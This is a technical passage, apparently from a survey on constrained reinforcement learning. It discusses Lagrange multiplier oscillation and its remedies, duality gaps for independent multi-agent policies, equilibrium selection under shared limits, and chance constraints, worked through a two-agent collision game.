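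Averaging also hides the problem at deployment. The usual theorems apply to a *mixture policy*, which picks one of the policies from training at random and runs it. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that a mixture requires storing every policy and that its safety guarantee holds only on average over the random pick. In the two-agent game, a developer who picks once and deploys that policy has a roughly even chance of deploying one that always collides. Averaging the parameters of neural networks instead doesn't fix this, because the resulting network may not reproduce their average behaviour.

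Averaging learning curves over several training runs can hide oscillation. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk while keeping its height below a threshold. The averaged curve looked stable, but in a single run the robot switched between walking upright, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which met the limit but failed the task.

### Damping the price

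One remedy is to make the Lagrange multiplier react faster, but the evidence seems to conflict. In experiments by Müller and colleagues, a larger step size made the oscillations faster but not smaller. Stooke and colleagues found that increasing the step size made them both faster and smaller, until they disappeared.

A likely explanation is that the two groups changed different things. Suppose the policy moves with step size $\eta_\pi$ and the price with step size $\eta_\lambda$. For small steps in the bilinear game, the quantity $u^2/\eta_\pi+v^2/\eta_\lambda$ stays constant. If the price starts at a distance $v_0$ from the right value and the policy starts at the right one, the policy swings by up to

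$$|u|_{\max}=|v_0|\sqrt{\eta_\pi/\eta_\lambda}.$$

The algorithm that Müller and colleagues analyse uses one step size for both the policy and the Lagrange multiplier, so the ratio between their step sizes stays the same. Stooke and colleagues raised only the multiplier's step size. This reduced the swings in constraint cost but also lowered reward, because the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the agents had little chance to learn the task.

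Their own proposal keeps the price's step size moderate and adds two terms from *PID control*, a standard technique in engineering. With $\Delta_k=J_c(\pi_k)-d$ for the current violation, and $(\cdot)_+$ meaning that negative values become zero, the price is

$$\lambda_k=\Big(K_P\,\Delta_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\big(J_c(\pi_k)-J_c(\pi_{k-1})\big)_+\Big)_+,\qquad I_k=(I_{k-1}+\Delta_k)_+.$$

The integral term $K_I I_k$ is the ordinary Lagrange multiplier. The proportional term $K_P\Delta_k$ depends on the current violation, so it falls as soon as the cost falls. The derivative term is positive when the cost is rising, even below the limit, and zero when the cost is falling.

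In the bilinear game, the proportional term is enough to stop the cycling. If the multiplier is updated using each policy's cost before the next policy update, and neither variable reaches its limits, the oscillations change in size by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\eta_\pi K_P}$ per iteration. With $K_P=0$, they never shrink. With $\eta_\pi=0.2$, $K_I=0.2$ and $K_P=1$, they shrink by about 11% per iteration.

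Stooke and colleagues measured total positive violations over training, which is essentially the strong regret. They tested four Safety Gym environments over a wide range of values for $K_I$, with four runs at each setting. Adding the proportional term reduced the total in all four environments whenever $K_I$ was below 0.1. In a further test, the derivative term removed the initial overshoot. They derived the extra damping for an idealised continuous-time system and left a rigorous analysis to future work.

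*Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a rival method, reports a less favourable result for PID control, with no significant improvement over the ordinary Lagrangian method even after much tuning. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal, the mean cost during training was 19.9 with no constraint, 16.7 with the ordinary method and 13.7 with PID control. The cost that one episode in a hundred exceeded was 68, 64 and 83 respectively, so PID control lowered the mean a little compared with the ordinary method but made the worst episodes worse.

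### Optimistic updates

A second remedy changes the direction of each step. An *optimistic* update replaces the current gradient $g_k$ with

$$2g_k-g_{k-1}=g_k+(g_k-g_{k-1}),$$

which assumes that the latest change in the gradient will repeat itself. On a circular path this extrapolation bends each step inwards. In the two-agent game at $\eta=0.2$, the distance to the solution now shrinks by about 2.1% per step in the long run, where the ordinary update makes it grow by 2%.

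Moskovitz and colleagues prove that changing only the multiplier update, and leaving the reinforcement learning algorithm alone, is not enough in general to ensure convergence. Their counterexample is again the bilinear game, though it fails only narrowly. At $\eta=0.2$ with one optimistic update, the distance from equilibrium grows by only about 0.09% per step. An optimistic multiplier update amounts to a proportional term whose strength equals the step size, which is slightly too weak to overcome the outward drift. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that this result may be connected to the lack of a convergence guarantee for PID control, but a stronger proportional term does make the same game converge, so the counterexample doesn't count against PID control in general.

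With optimistic updates to both the policy and the Lagrange multiplier, ReLOAD has *last-iterate convergence*, meaning that the current policy and multiplier approach a solution without averaging. The proof covers the version that works with occupation measures. The practical version works with policies, for which the Lagrangian lacks the structure the proof needs, and Moskovitz and colleagues say that a theory for it is missing. They tested it on five simulated control tasks chosen because standard agents oscillate on them. ReLOAD ended training with a higher reward, after a deduction for violations, than the ordinary method, PID control and a fixed multiplier. The walking robot learned to move forward on its knees, which satisfied both the height limit and the task.

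### Adding curvature

The third remedy reshapes the Lagrangian so that it is no longer flat along each variable. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, add a bonus for randomness in the policy and a quadratic term in the price:

$$L_\tau(\pi,\lambda)=L(\pi,\lambda)+\tau\Big(\mathcal{H}(\pi)+\tfrac12\lambda^2\Big).$$

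Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its actions are, and $\tau$ controls the strength of this *regularisation*. The new problem has exactly one solution, and the method spirals towards it if the steps are small enough.

That solution is slightly wrong for the original problem, and in the two-agent game the error is on the unsafe side. The quadratic term pulls the price down at every step, so only a lasting violation can hold it up. Setting the derivative of $L_\tau$ with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives

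$$x=\tfrac12+\tau\lambda.$$

With $\tau=0.05$, the agents settle at a collision rate of about 55%, above the limit of 50%. A designer can compensate by giving the algorithm a stricter limit than the real one. Ding and colleagues show that a suitably stricter limit removes the violation from the last policy, both for this method and for an optimistic one they develop alongside it.

Müller and colleagues extended the regularised method to several constraints and to environments the algorithm must learn as it runs. They proved strong regret grows no faster than about $K^{0.93}$ over $K$ episodes, the first guarantee of this kind for a primal-dual method. The share of episodes with more than a given amount of violation therefore goes to zero, though slowly. By the bound alone, halving the average violation takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. Their method did better than the bound in simulations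 with settings they chose by trial.

For single-agent problems, Lu and colleagues improved the known rates with a regularised method. They also compared earlier results by how many policy-gradient evaluations each needs to bring the last policy within an error $\epsilon$ of both the best reward and the limit. The fourth column below is calculated from the third and ignores logarithmic factors.

| Source | Method | Evaluations needed | Extra work to halve $\epsilon$ | Restriction |
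|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | Regularised | $1/\epsilon^{10}$ | 1,024 times | Episodes of fixed length |
| Ding and colleagues | Regularised | $1/\epsilon^{6}$ | 64 times | One constraint; any state can be a starting state |
| Ding and colleagues | Optimistic | $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ | A fixed amount | As above; the constants may be arbitrarily large |
| Lu and colleagues | One policy update per price update | $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ | About 11 times | A good initial policy |
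| Lu and colleagues | Many policy updates per price update | $1/\epsilon^{2}$ | 4 times | An accurate policy solution at every price |

These are upper bounds on the work required, so they don't tell a designer which method is fastest on a given robot. They do show that a primal-dual method can converge to one usable policy. However, it is still the *expected* cost of that policy that is close to the budget, and the policies before it may violate the limit.

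### When the budget is extreme

Oscillation requires a budget that makes the agents trade reward against cost. Moskovitz and colleagues explain the two extremes informally, assuming nonnegative costs. If the budget equals the largest possible cost, the Lagrange multiplier can only fall, and once it reaches zero the agents ignore the constraint. If the budget is zero, every update adds $\eta J_c(\pi_k)\ge 0$, so the multiplier can only rise. The cost term eventually dominates the combined reward, and the agents ignore the task.

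This second outcome is avoidable in the two-agent game. With a budget of zero, a step size of 0.2 and an initial Lagrange multiplier of 0.05, the agents collide five times. The multiplier is then 1.05, the agents switch to action 1, and nothing changes after that. They earn 3, the best possible reward without collisions. The multiplier stops rising because the cost is exactly zero. If the agents kept a 1% chance of colliding, perhaps because their policy always stays partly random, the multiplier would rise by 0.002 every iteration indefinitely. A budget of zero is therefore awkward for these algorithms in practice as well as in their proofs.

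Moskovitz and colleagues found that the thresholds commonly used with one popular suite of constrained control tasks were extreme, chosen to avoid oscillation. Smooth training at these thresholds is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm will be stable at an intermediate one.

### What "zero violation" means in these theorems

Some algorithms guarantee more than convergence. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, with high probability, every policy their algorithm executes has zero constraint violation, including those it uses to explore. The algorithm deliberately overestimates unknown costs and runs only policies that look safe under the overestimate. This removes both the initial run of violations and the cancellation between episodes.

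However, "violation" refers to the policy, which counts as safe if its expected cost is within the threshold. In the two-agent game, a policy that collides in half of all games has zero violation at a budget of 1/2. The paper's "stepwise" constraints bound the expected cost at a particular step, so they still allow a collision there if it is rare enough. "With high probability" covers the risk that the algorithm's estimates are wrong, but a run can contain collisions even when all the estimates are right.

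This guarantee requires knowing in advance a policy whose expected costs are strictly below every threshold, as well as the values of those costs. Li and colleagues suggest a cautious rule-based driving program as an example. If no such policy is known, their extended algorithm first has to find one, and the total violation is then bounded by a constant instead of zero. Like the Slater condition, this requirement rules out a threshold of zero.

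### Several learning agents

Several agents can also violate a constraint together when each takes a step that would be safe by itself. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) presents two algorithms for cooperative agents that share a reward and have separate cost limits. The first, MACPO, updates the agents one after another, and each update takes account of those already made. The second, MAPPO-Lagrangian, uses adaptive Lagrange multipliers of the kind described above.

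Their central theorem concerns an idealised procedure. In each iteration, every policy in the sequence earns at least as much as the last, and every agent's expected cost stays within its limit. The proof bounds the new cost $J^i(\bar\pi)$ of agent $i$ by three terms:

$$J^i(\bar\pi)\le J^i(\pi)+L^i_\pi(\bar\pi^i)+\nu^i\sum_{h=1}^{n}D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^h,\bar\pi^h),\qquad \nu^i=\frac{4\gamma\max|A^i|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

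The first term is the old cost, and the second estimates the change due to agent $i$'s own new policy. The third is a safety margin for the policy changes of all $n$ agents. $D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far an agent's action probabilities have shifted in the state where they shifted most, and $A^i$ measures how much a single action can change the agent's expected cost. If all agents change their policies little enough, each one can stay within its limit using only its own estimate.

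The margin is very large for long tasks. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\max|A^i|=1$, $\nu^i$ is 39,600, so a combined shift of only 0.001 adds 39.6 to the bound, which would exhaust many budgets. The theorem also covers the first policy in the sequence, so training has to start from a policy that already meets every limit.

Practical versions replace these exact quantities with approximations. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) describes how MACPO approximates the reward and cost as linear functions near the current policy and, when no permissible step exists, takes a step aimed only at reducing cost. The paper concludes that, because of sampling error and these approximations, the neural-network version does not guarantee that every trajectory satisfies the constraint. The idealised theorem doesn't guarantee this either, since it limits an expectation. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports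 that MAPPO-Lagrangian takes less computing time on most of the challenging tasks but does not guarantee that hard constraints are satisfied.

Gu and colleagues report that both algorithms consistently satisfied the constraints on two sets of simulated robot tasks that they built, with rewards comparable to those of the baselines, so the approximations can work well in those tasks. The results are less informative about collisions, because in their model each agent's immediate cost depends only on the state and that agent's own action. Other agents can raise an agent's cost only later, by changing the state. The two-agent game doesn't fit this model, because the cost of choosing action 2 is 0 or 1 depending on what the other agent chooses in the same step.

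## What changes when several agents share one limit?

The Lagrange multiplier cycle in the last section came from a single optimiser that chose both agents' actions together. On average, that optimiser still got the right answer, a reward of 3.5 with collisions half the time. Two agents who randomise separately cannot always do this, because with independent agents a multiplier may fail to lead to the best feasible policy.

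### Why a single agent has no duality gap

The last section wrote the constrained problem as a maximum over policies of a minimum over prices. Its value $P$, the *primal value*, is the reward of the best feasible policy. A method that works through prices reverses the order. It finds the best policy for each price and then looks for the price at which that best score is lowest, which gives the *dual value*:

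$$D=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\max_\pi\,L(\pi,\lambda).$$

$D$ is never below $P$. A feasible policy incurs no penalty for violation, so under any Lagrange multiplier it scores at least its own reward, and the best policy for that multiplier scores at least as much. The difference $D-P$ is the *duality gap*, and *strong duality* means that the gap is zero.

With one agent, the duality gap is zero, a result that Alatur and colleagues credit to Paternain and co-authors (2019). Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024) give a short version of the argument in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Expected reward and cost are linear in the occupation measure, and the set of all occupation measures is *convex*, meaning that any weighted average of two policies' occupation measures $\nu$ and $\nu'$ is itself the occupation measure of a single policy. Under these conditions,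 a standard minimax theorem allows the maximum and minimum to be swapped.

The same proof covers a group of agents under one controller, which can choose any distribution over joint actions. It breaks down when the agents must choose independently. For two agents, an occupation measure comes from a product policy only if

$$\nu(s,a_1,a_2)\,\nu(s)=\nu_1(s,a_1)\,\nu_2(s,a_2),$$

where $\nu(s)$ is the share of time in state $s$, and $\nu_i(s,a_i)$ is the share in which the state is $s$ and agent $i$ picks $a_i$. In the two-agent game, "always (1,1)" and "always (2,2)" both satisfy this equation. An even blend of them, the shared coin from the first section, does not: the pair (2,2) has a share of 1/2, but the product on the right is only 1/4.

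### The gap in the two-agent game

Let agent 1 pick action 2 with probability $p$ and agent 2 independently pick it with probability $q$. The expected reward is

$$R(p,q)=3-p-q+3pq,$$

and the expected cost is $pq$, which may be at most 1/2. For a given collision probability $m=pq$, the sum $p+q$ is smallest when both equal $\sqrt m$, so the best reward at that collision rate is

$$3-2\sqrt m+3m.$$

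This equals 3 when $m=0$, then falls, and rises above 3 only once $m$ exceeds 4/9. At the limit, $m=1/2$, it reaches $4.5-\sqrt2\approx3.09$, the primal value for independent agents.

For the dual value, the score at price $\lambda$ is

$$L=3-p-q+3pq+\lambda\big(\tfrac12-pq\big).$$

With $q$ fixed this is a straight line in $p$, and the reverse is also true, so neither agent can gain from randomising. The highest score always belongs to one of the four fixed action pairs. The mixed pairs score $2+\lambda/2$ and never win, which leaves

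$$\max_{p,q}L=\max\big\{3+\tfrac{\lambda}{2},\;4-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big\}.$$

The second term is larger when $\lambda<1$, and the first is larger when $\lambda>1$. The minimum is at $\lambda=1$, where both terms equal 3.5. The duality gap is therefore $3.5-(4.5-\sqrt2)=\sqrt2-1$, or about 0.41.

| Joint policy | Collision probability | Reward | Score at price 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (1,1) | 0 | 3 | 3.5 |
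| Always (2,2) | 1 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Best independent policy, $p=q\approx0.71$ | 1/2 | 3.09 | 3.09 |
| Shared coin between (1,1) and (2,2) | 1/2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Each agent tosses its own coin, $p=q=\tfrac12$ | 1/4 | 2.75 | 3 |

At the optimal Lagrange multiplier, "always collide" ties for the highest score. The best independent policy uses the budget exactly, so it scores 3.09 at every multiplier, while the highest score is always at least 3.5. Tuning the multiplier therefore can't make an optimiser choose the best independent policy.

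The shared coin achieves 3.5, and this holds more generally. With the Lagrange multiplier fixed, the agents face an ordinary cooperative problem without constraints, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. Any deterministic policy is a product policy, so requiring the agents to act independently doesn't lower the optimal value of this problem. Chen, Huang and Zhou conclude that the dual value for independent agents equals the primal value for agents who may correlate their actions. Independent agents therefore have a duality gap exactly when no optimal correlated policy is a product policy.

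The case in the last row of the table can arise by mistake in practice with the mixture policies from the last section, where a random draw selects one iteration of training. If both agents load their policies from the same draw, they act as they would with the shared coin, provided they draw again for each game. If each agent draws its own iteration, their actions differ half the time and they earn 2.75, which is less than they would earn by never colliding.

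Alatur and colleagues find a similar failure in a small grid world. Two agents start in the same corner of a 4×4 grid and have six steps to collect rewards and reach a target. They collide if they share a square other than the start or the target, and the expected number of collisions may be at most 0.1. One solution to the dual problem has them collide once in every run, ten times the limit. Alatur and colleagues instead propose that the agents take turns solving a one-agent problem, and this method converged to a collision probability of 0.1.

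A gap is possible in such games but not inevitable. Alatur and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments that penalized costs in cooperative games gave good results, though the methods had no guarantees.

### How hard is the problem for independent agents?

With one agent, the constrained problem is a linear program in the occupation measure and can be solved in polynomial time. With several cooperating agents and no constraint, standard dynamic programming finds an optimal deterministic policy. Chen, Huang and Zhou show that when there are both several agents and a constraint, the independence requirement adds the quadratic equations above, and the problem is no longer convex. They know of no polynomial-time algorithm for problems of this type and cite an argument that the type is probably NP-complete. This doesn't prove that the constrained multi-agent problem is hard, since a special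 case can be easier than the general class.

They also build a one-state example in which a price does worse than in the two-agent game. Two agents earn a reward when their actions match. Two constraints require them to spend at least one-sixteenth of their discounted time on the action pair (0,0) and at least one-sixteenth on (1,1). The best independent policy has both agents pick action 0 a quarter of the time, for a total reward of 1.25. With a shared signal they could match every time and earn 2, so the gap is 0.75. The primal-dual method switches between always playing (0,0) and always playing (1,1). Each of these policies spends no time on the other pair, so every policy the method produces is infeasible.

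Chen, Huang and Zhou compare the primal-dual method with a *primal* method, which uses no Lagrange multiplier. At each iteration, if a constraint is violated by more than a set tolerance, all agents adjust their policies to reduce the violation. Otherwise, they adjust them to raise the reward. From suitable starting points, this method comes close to the best independent policy in the example above. In a second example, the primal-dual method does better. It finds the optimum in one iteration, while the primal method never becomes feasible from certain starting points. The primal method has its own error term, which depends on how far the effect of a joint action differs from the sum of the agents' separate effects. They differ, for example, when a collision requires both agents.

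Their convergence theorem for the primal-dual method deserves some caution. It bounds the expected constraint shortfall of a policy drawn at random from training, with each shortfall weighted by the ceiling on its multiplier. The bound is twice the duality gap plus a term that vanishes with longer training, so in the first example it tends to 1.5. But every policy that training produces there misses a requirement by 1/8, and the ceiling is at least 14.6 because no independent policy can satisfy both requirements by a margin of more than 3/8. The weighted shortfall is therefore at least 1.8 however long training lasts, which exceeds the limiting bound of 1.5.

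The proof is wrong because it compares the algorithm's Lagrange multipliers with one that should stay fixed for the whole run, but then chooses that multiplier again for each iteration, depending on whether the iteration met the constraint. If the multiplier stays fixed, the argument bounds only the net total of the errors, so they can still cancel as described in the previous section.

### Two stable outcomes at the same price

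So far, the two agents have changed actions together whenever that raised their joint score at the given price. Agents that learn separately compare only their own options. Suppose both pick action 2 at price $\lambda$, so each receives $4-\lambda$. If one agent alone switches to action 1, it avoids the collision but leaves the pair mismatched, so it receives 2. It gains by switching only if $\lambda>2$, whereas a single optimiser would move both agents once $\lambda>1$.

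With the settings used earlier, the single optimiser first switched after 10 collisions. Agents that start at (2,2) and respond separately collide 20 times before the price passes 2. Both then switch, because action 1 is now better for each agent whatever the other does.

The agents also don't switch back, because an agent that moves alone from (1,1) to action 2 lowers the reward from 3 to 2. That move causes no collision, so the price doesn't affect the agent's choice. The price drops to zero, and the agents keep earning 3 without using their allowance for collisions. Agents that start at (1,1) never collide. At every price from 0 to 2, both "always collide" and "never collide" are Nash equilibria of the priced game, and the starting point determines which one the agents reach.

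There is a third equilibrium, in which both agents randomise. An agent prefers action 2 when the other agent picks it with a probability above

$$q^*(\lambda)=\frac{1}{3-\lambda}\qquad(0\le\lambda<2).$$

At $\lambda=3-\sqrt2\approx1.59$, this threshold is $\sqrt{1/2}$, the probability with which the best independent policy picks action 2. That policy is therefore an equilibrium at this $\lambda$, even though no value of $\lambda$ makes it the highest-scoring policy. Learning agents are unlikely to stay there. If one agent picks action 2 slightly more than 71% of the time, the other does best by always picking it, and the first then does best by always picking it too. A small deviation in the other direction leads both to action 1.

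An algorithm that trains agents to find an equilibrium at the current penalty weight therefore doesn't specify which equilibrium they reach. A designer who wants the safe one has to select it another way, such as by starting training from a collision-free policy.

### Why some papers report no gap

Several papers prove or claim strong duality for constrained games, which appears to contradict this counterexample. The conflict disappears in one case and remains in two others, depending on which policies each theorem allows.

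*Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game* (Chen, Ma and Zhou, 2022) lets the agents correlate their actions. A joint policy recommends an action to each agent, possibly using a shared signal, and an agent may replace its recommended action with another, which it may choose at random. A feasible joint policy is a *constrained correlated equilibrium* if no agent can raise its own reward through replacements that keep the policy feasible. The shared-coin policy is an example. It always recommends the same action to both agents, so an agent that switches gets 2 instead of 3 if it was told to pick action 1, and 2 instead of 4 if it was told to pick action 2.

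Their strong duality theorem holds the joint policy fixed and lets one agent choose its replacements. This is a one-agent problem, and the trajectory distributions the agent can produce form a convex set. The theorem also assumes a version of the Slater condition for these replacements. It does not contradict Alatur and colleagues, because it never optimises over two independent policies at once.

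The algorithm built on this result can exceed the limit by more than the theorem allows. At each iteration, it finds any approximate correlated equilibrium of the game with costs penalized by the current multipliers, then updates the multipliers. At the end, it returns the policy from one iteration chosen at random. In the two-agent game, "always (2,2)" is such an equilibrium for any multiplier up to 2. If the solver returns that equilibrium whenever it is available, the multiplier climbs to about 2, and the policies then alternate between always colliding and never colliding. The returned policy therefore has a roughly even chance of always colliding, which exceeds the limit by 1/2. The expected excess stays near 1/4, although the theorem bounds it by a quantity that goes to zero. As with the coin, if the agents share a fresh draw for every game, their average cost is close to the limit.

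Feng, Dorothy and Fu (2025), in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, make the stronger claim that strong duality holds for independent policies in potential games under the Slater condition on each agent's replies. The two-agent game meets this condition but has a duality gap of 0.41, so the theorem cannot be right as stated. They adapt the proof for correlated equilibria and assert that the trajectory distributions form a convex set. This is true when one agent varies its behaviour while the others' behaviour stays fixed, but false when all agents vary theirs independently, as the blend of (1,1) and (2,2) showed.

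The convergence analysis by Feng and colleagues still holds, because it uses duality only for one agent's problem with the other agents' policies held fixed, where duality is valid. However, in their bound on violations they choose the comparison price separately for each iteration, which is the same faulty step as before, and their algorithm also returns a random pick. The case of a solver that prefers (2,2) counts against their bound too, because "always (2,2)" is a Nash equilibrium of the priced game as well as a correlated equilibrium.

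The third claim, made in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (2023), is that strong duality holds for teams whose members each see only part of the state. Khan and Subramanian develop the result in the July 2023 version of *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*. They state explicitly that the agents have no common source of randomness. Their model includes the two-agent game as a special case in which the agents observe nothing and, after the first step, enter a state where nothing further happens. The theorem therefore implies a gap of zero for that game, which contradicts the calculation above.

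The proof lets each agent draw its entire policy at random before the first step, independently of the others. It needs a way to average two such arrangements that stays within the set and under which the Lagrangian is convex, in a problem that minimises cost. There are two candidates:

- Averaging each agent's distribution separately keeps the agents independent. Applied to (1,1) and (2,2), it gives a reward of 2.75 instead of the average of 3 and 4, so the convexity fails.
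- Averaging the joint distributions gives 3.5, as required. But the result is the shared coin, and the agents are no longer independent.

The proof uses a property that the set has under the first kind of average and a property that the function has under the second. If the agents can draw their policies jointly, using a random seed that they all receive before they start, both properties hold under the second kind and the proof works. This may be an easy fix for a designer, since the agents don't need to communicate while they act. They do need a new seed for each game, because a team that draws once and keeps the result could end up with "always collide" in every game.

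### Keeping the price in play

*The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (Das et al., 2025) solves the constrained game with a sequence of policies rather than a single one, so the agents' behaviour keeps changing over time. At the current multiplier, the agents solve an unconstrained game, called a *Lagrangian game*, in which the multiplier-weighted costs are subtracted from the rewards. They play its solution for a fixed number of steps, then use the costs that occurred to update the multiplier, which defines the next Lagrangian game.

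The guarantee for this sequence holds with probability one. The last section's bound on summed violations explains why, because it also applies to the costs that actually occur. If $\hat C_k$ is that cost in round $k$ and $d$ is the budget per round, then after $K$ rounds

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat C_k-d\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_{K+1}-\lambda_1}{\eta K}.$$

This inequality holds for each run separately because it contains no expectation. If the price grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the right-hand side goes to zero, so in the limit each run's average cost is at most the budget.

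The limit still applies to an average, now taken over time instead of over trajectories. In the two-agent game, if both agents play the highest-scoring pair of actions at each price, they are certain to collide every second round forever, yet they still comply with the limit. Such an average may suit a limit on energy use, but not a rule against disabling another agent.

The method does get around the duality gap, because both agents can see the multiplier and use it like the traffic light in the first section. Each picks action 2 when the multiplier is below 1 and action 1 when it is above 1, so they coordinate without a coin and earn 3.5 on average. This works only while the multiplier keeps changing. If a developer freezes it at the end of training and deploys the last policy, the agents lose the signal and may be left with the policy that always collides.

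### When each agent keeps its own copy of the price

Using one public multiplier requires someone to measure the shared cost and announce the result. In a decentralised system, each agent may instead keep its own copy, $\lambda_i$, and update it from its own estimate of the violation, so the copies can differ.

A simple scheme has the agents average their copies with those of their neighbours before each update:

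$$\lambda_{i,k+1}=\max\Big\{0,\ \sum_{j=1}^{n}w_{ij}\lambda_{j,k}+\eta\,\hat g_{i,k}\Big\}.$$

Here $\hat g_{i,k}$ is agent $i$'s estimate of the violation $J_c(\pi_k)-d$, and the weights $w_{ij}$ are non-negative and sum to 1 over $i$ and over $j$. Averaging therefore leaves the mean price $\bar\lambda_k$ unchanged, and only the estimates and the floor at zero can move it. Summing over $K$ iterations gives

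$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big)\;\le\;\frac{\bar\lambda_{K+1}-\bar\lambda_1}{\eta K}+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}e_k,$$

where $e_k$ is the amount by which the agents' average estimate falls short of the true violation. If the prices stay bounded, disagreement alone does not push the average cost over the limit. Underestimating the cost does, and one for one: if the agents miss a tenth of a collision per game on average, the bound allows the true rate to exceed the budget by a tenth. Such errors are likely when an agent sees only the collisions near it. As before, the bound covers only the net violation.

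Disagreement causes a different problem, in how the agents respond. Alatur and colleagues prove that a potential game with a single common price is still a potential game, so that existing learning algorithms for potential games apply. Different prices can destroy this property. In the two-agent game, follow a loop in which one agent moves at a time:

$$(1,1)\to(2,1)\to(2,2)\to(1,2)\to(1,1).$$

In a potential game, the moving agents' gains must sum to zero around any such loop, because the potential returns to its starting value. Here the gains are $-1$, $2-\lambda_2$, $-(2-\lambda_1)$ and $+1$. Their sum is $\lambda_1-\lambda_2$, which is zero only if $\lambda_1=\lambda_2$.

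The average price also predicts the agents' behavior poorly, because the highest price determines when the collisions stop. At (2,2), if the prices are 1.9 and 1.9, neither agent changes its action. Prices of 2.1 and 0.5 have a much lower average, but the first agent then prefers action 1, and once it switches, the second does too.

### Who gives way?

In the two-agent game, both agents receive the same reward, so they share any loss from the limit equally. When rewards differ, a limit on the total doesn't determine which agents give up reward. Tabas and colleagues raised this question about shared networks, and a small variation on the game shows why it matters.

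Two cars meet at a junction, and each either goes or waits. Each car earns 1 if it goes and 0 if it waits. The cost is 1 if both go and 0 otherwise, and its expected value may be at most 1/2. If the cars go with independent probabilities $p$ and $q$, they earn $p$ and $q$ on average, and the constraint is $pq\le1/2$.

Every pair with $pq=1/2$ is a constrained Nash equilibrium, because neither car can go more often without breaking the limit. At one extreme, the first car always goes and earns 1, while the second goes half the time and earns 1/2. The roles are reversed at the other extreme. These two extremes have the highest total earnings of all the equilibria, 1.5, and the even split, where each car goes 71% of the time, has the lowest, about 1.41. Alatur and colleagues show that a feasible policy that maximises the potential function is always a constrained Nash equilibrium. The potential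 in this game is $p+q$, so an algorithm that maximises it selects one of the extremes, where only one car holds back to meet the limit.

This game has no duality gap, because independent cars can reach the dual value of 1.5. Unequal treatment is therefore a separate problem from the failure of strong duality. A shared signal also helps here, by letting the cars split the waiting evenly without reducing the total reward. With the signal, both cars go in half of all games and take turns waiting in the other half. Each then earns 0.75, for a total of 1.5, and the expected cost is exactly 1/2.

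The junction also shows why Chen, Ma and Zhou require random replacements when they define equilibrium under a constraint. Suppose the first car always waits and the second always goes. If the first car could only switch to always going, it would cause a collision every time and break the limit, so the arrangement would count as an equilibrium. If it can instead go at random half the time, it stays within the limit and earns 1/2.

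When each agent keeps its own copy of the Lagrange multiplier, how they share the burden can depend on arbitrary starting values. A car goes if its multiplier times the probability that the other car goes is less than 1. Suppose the first car's multiplier starts at 0.95 and the second's at 0.25, and both cars observe every collision and apply the same update without averaging their multipliers. The multipliers then stay 0.7 apart. The second car's multiplier stays below 1, so it always goes. The first car's multiplier hovers around 1, and it waits in every second game. Over time the first car earns 0.5 per game and the second earns 1, with the shared limit satisfied on average.

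An owner who can set the starting price therefore has a reason to set it low. Exchanging and averaging the prices removes that advantage but doesn't determine who waits. At a common price above 1, "the first car waits" and "the second car waits" are both equilibria. A designer who cares about the division has to specify it separately, through a budget for each agent, a rule for taking turns, or a minimum reward for each agent.

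## What do chance constraints and tail-risk limits add?

If limiting the average cost is too weak, a designer can limit the probability of a violation (a *chance constraint*) or the average cost of the worst outcomes (a *tail-risk limit*). In the two-agent game, a chance constraint adds nothing because the expected cost is already the probability of a collision. A chance constraint differs from an expected-cost constraint when a task has many steps or when some violations cost more than others.

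### Three probabilities and a tail average

Papers use "chance constraint" for limits on quite different probabilities. In the table below, $\delta$ is the tolerated probability and $\mu_\gamma^\pi$ is the occupation measure.

| Form | Formula | What the probability describes |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step | $\mathbb{P}_\pi[s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}}]\le\delta$ for every $t$ | How many trajectories are unsafe at step $t$ |
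| Whole-trajectory | $\mathbb{P}_\pi[s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}}\text{ for some }t\le H]\le\delta$ | How many trajectories are ever unsafe |
| Discounted | $\mathbb{P}_{s\sim\mu_\gamma^\pi}[s\in S_{\text{unsafe}}]\le\delta$ | How much discounted time is unsafe |

The choice matters a lot over long tasks. If each of 1,000 steps has an independent 0.1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. If the steps are not independent, it can be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. The next table compares three policies at $\gamma=0.99$, each with one violation per trajectory on average.

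| When violations occur | Chance at each step | Share of discounted time | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step of one trajectory in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Independently at each step | 0.1% | 0.1% | 63% |
| Once in every trajectory, at a random step | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% |

Only the whole-trajectory form distinguishes these policies. A rule such as "do not disable another agent" usually needs that form, because an agent disabled once may stay disabled.

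The same arithmetic applies across agents. If ten agents each violate a rule independently with probability 1%, the chance that at least one does so is $1-0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%. If their violations always coincide, the chance is 1%, and if they never coincide, it is 10%.

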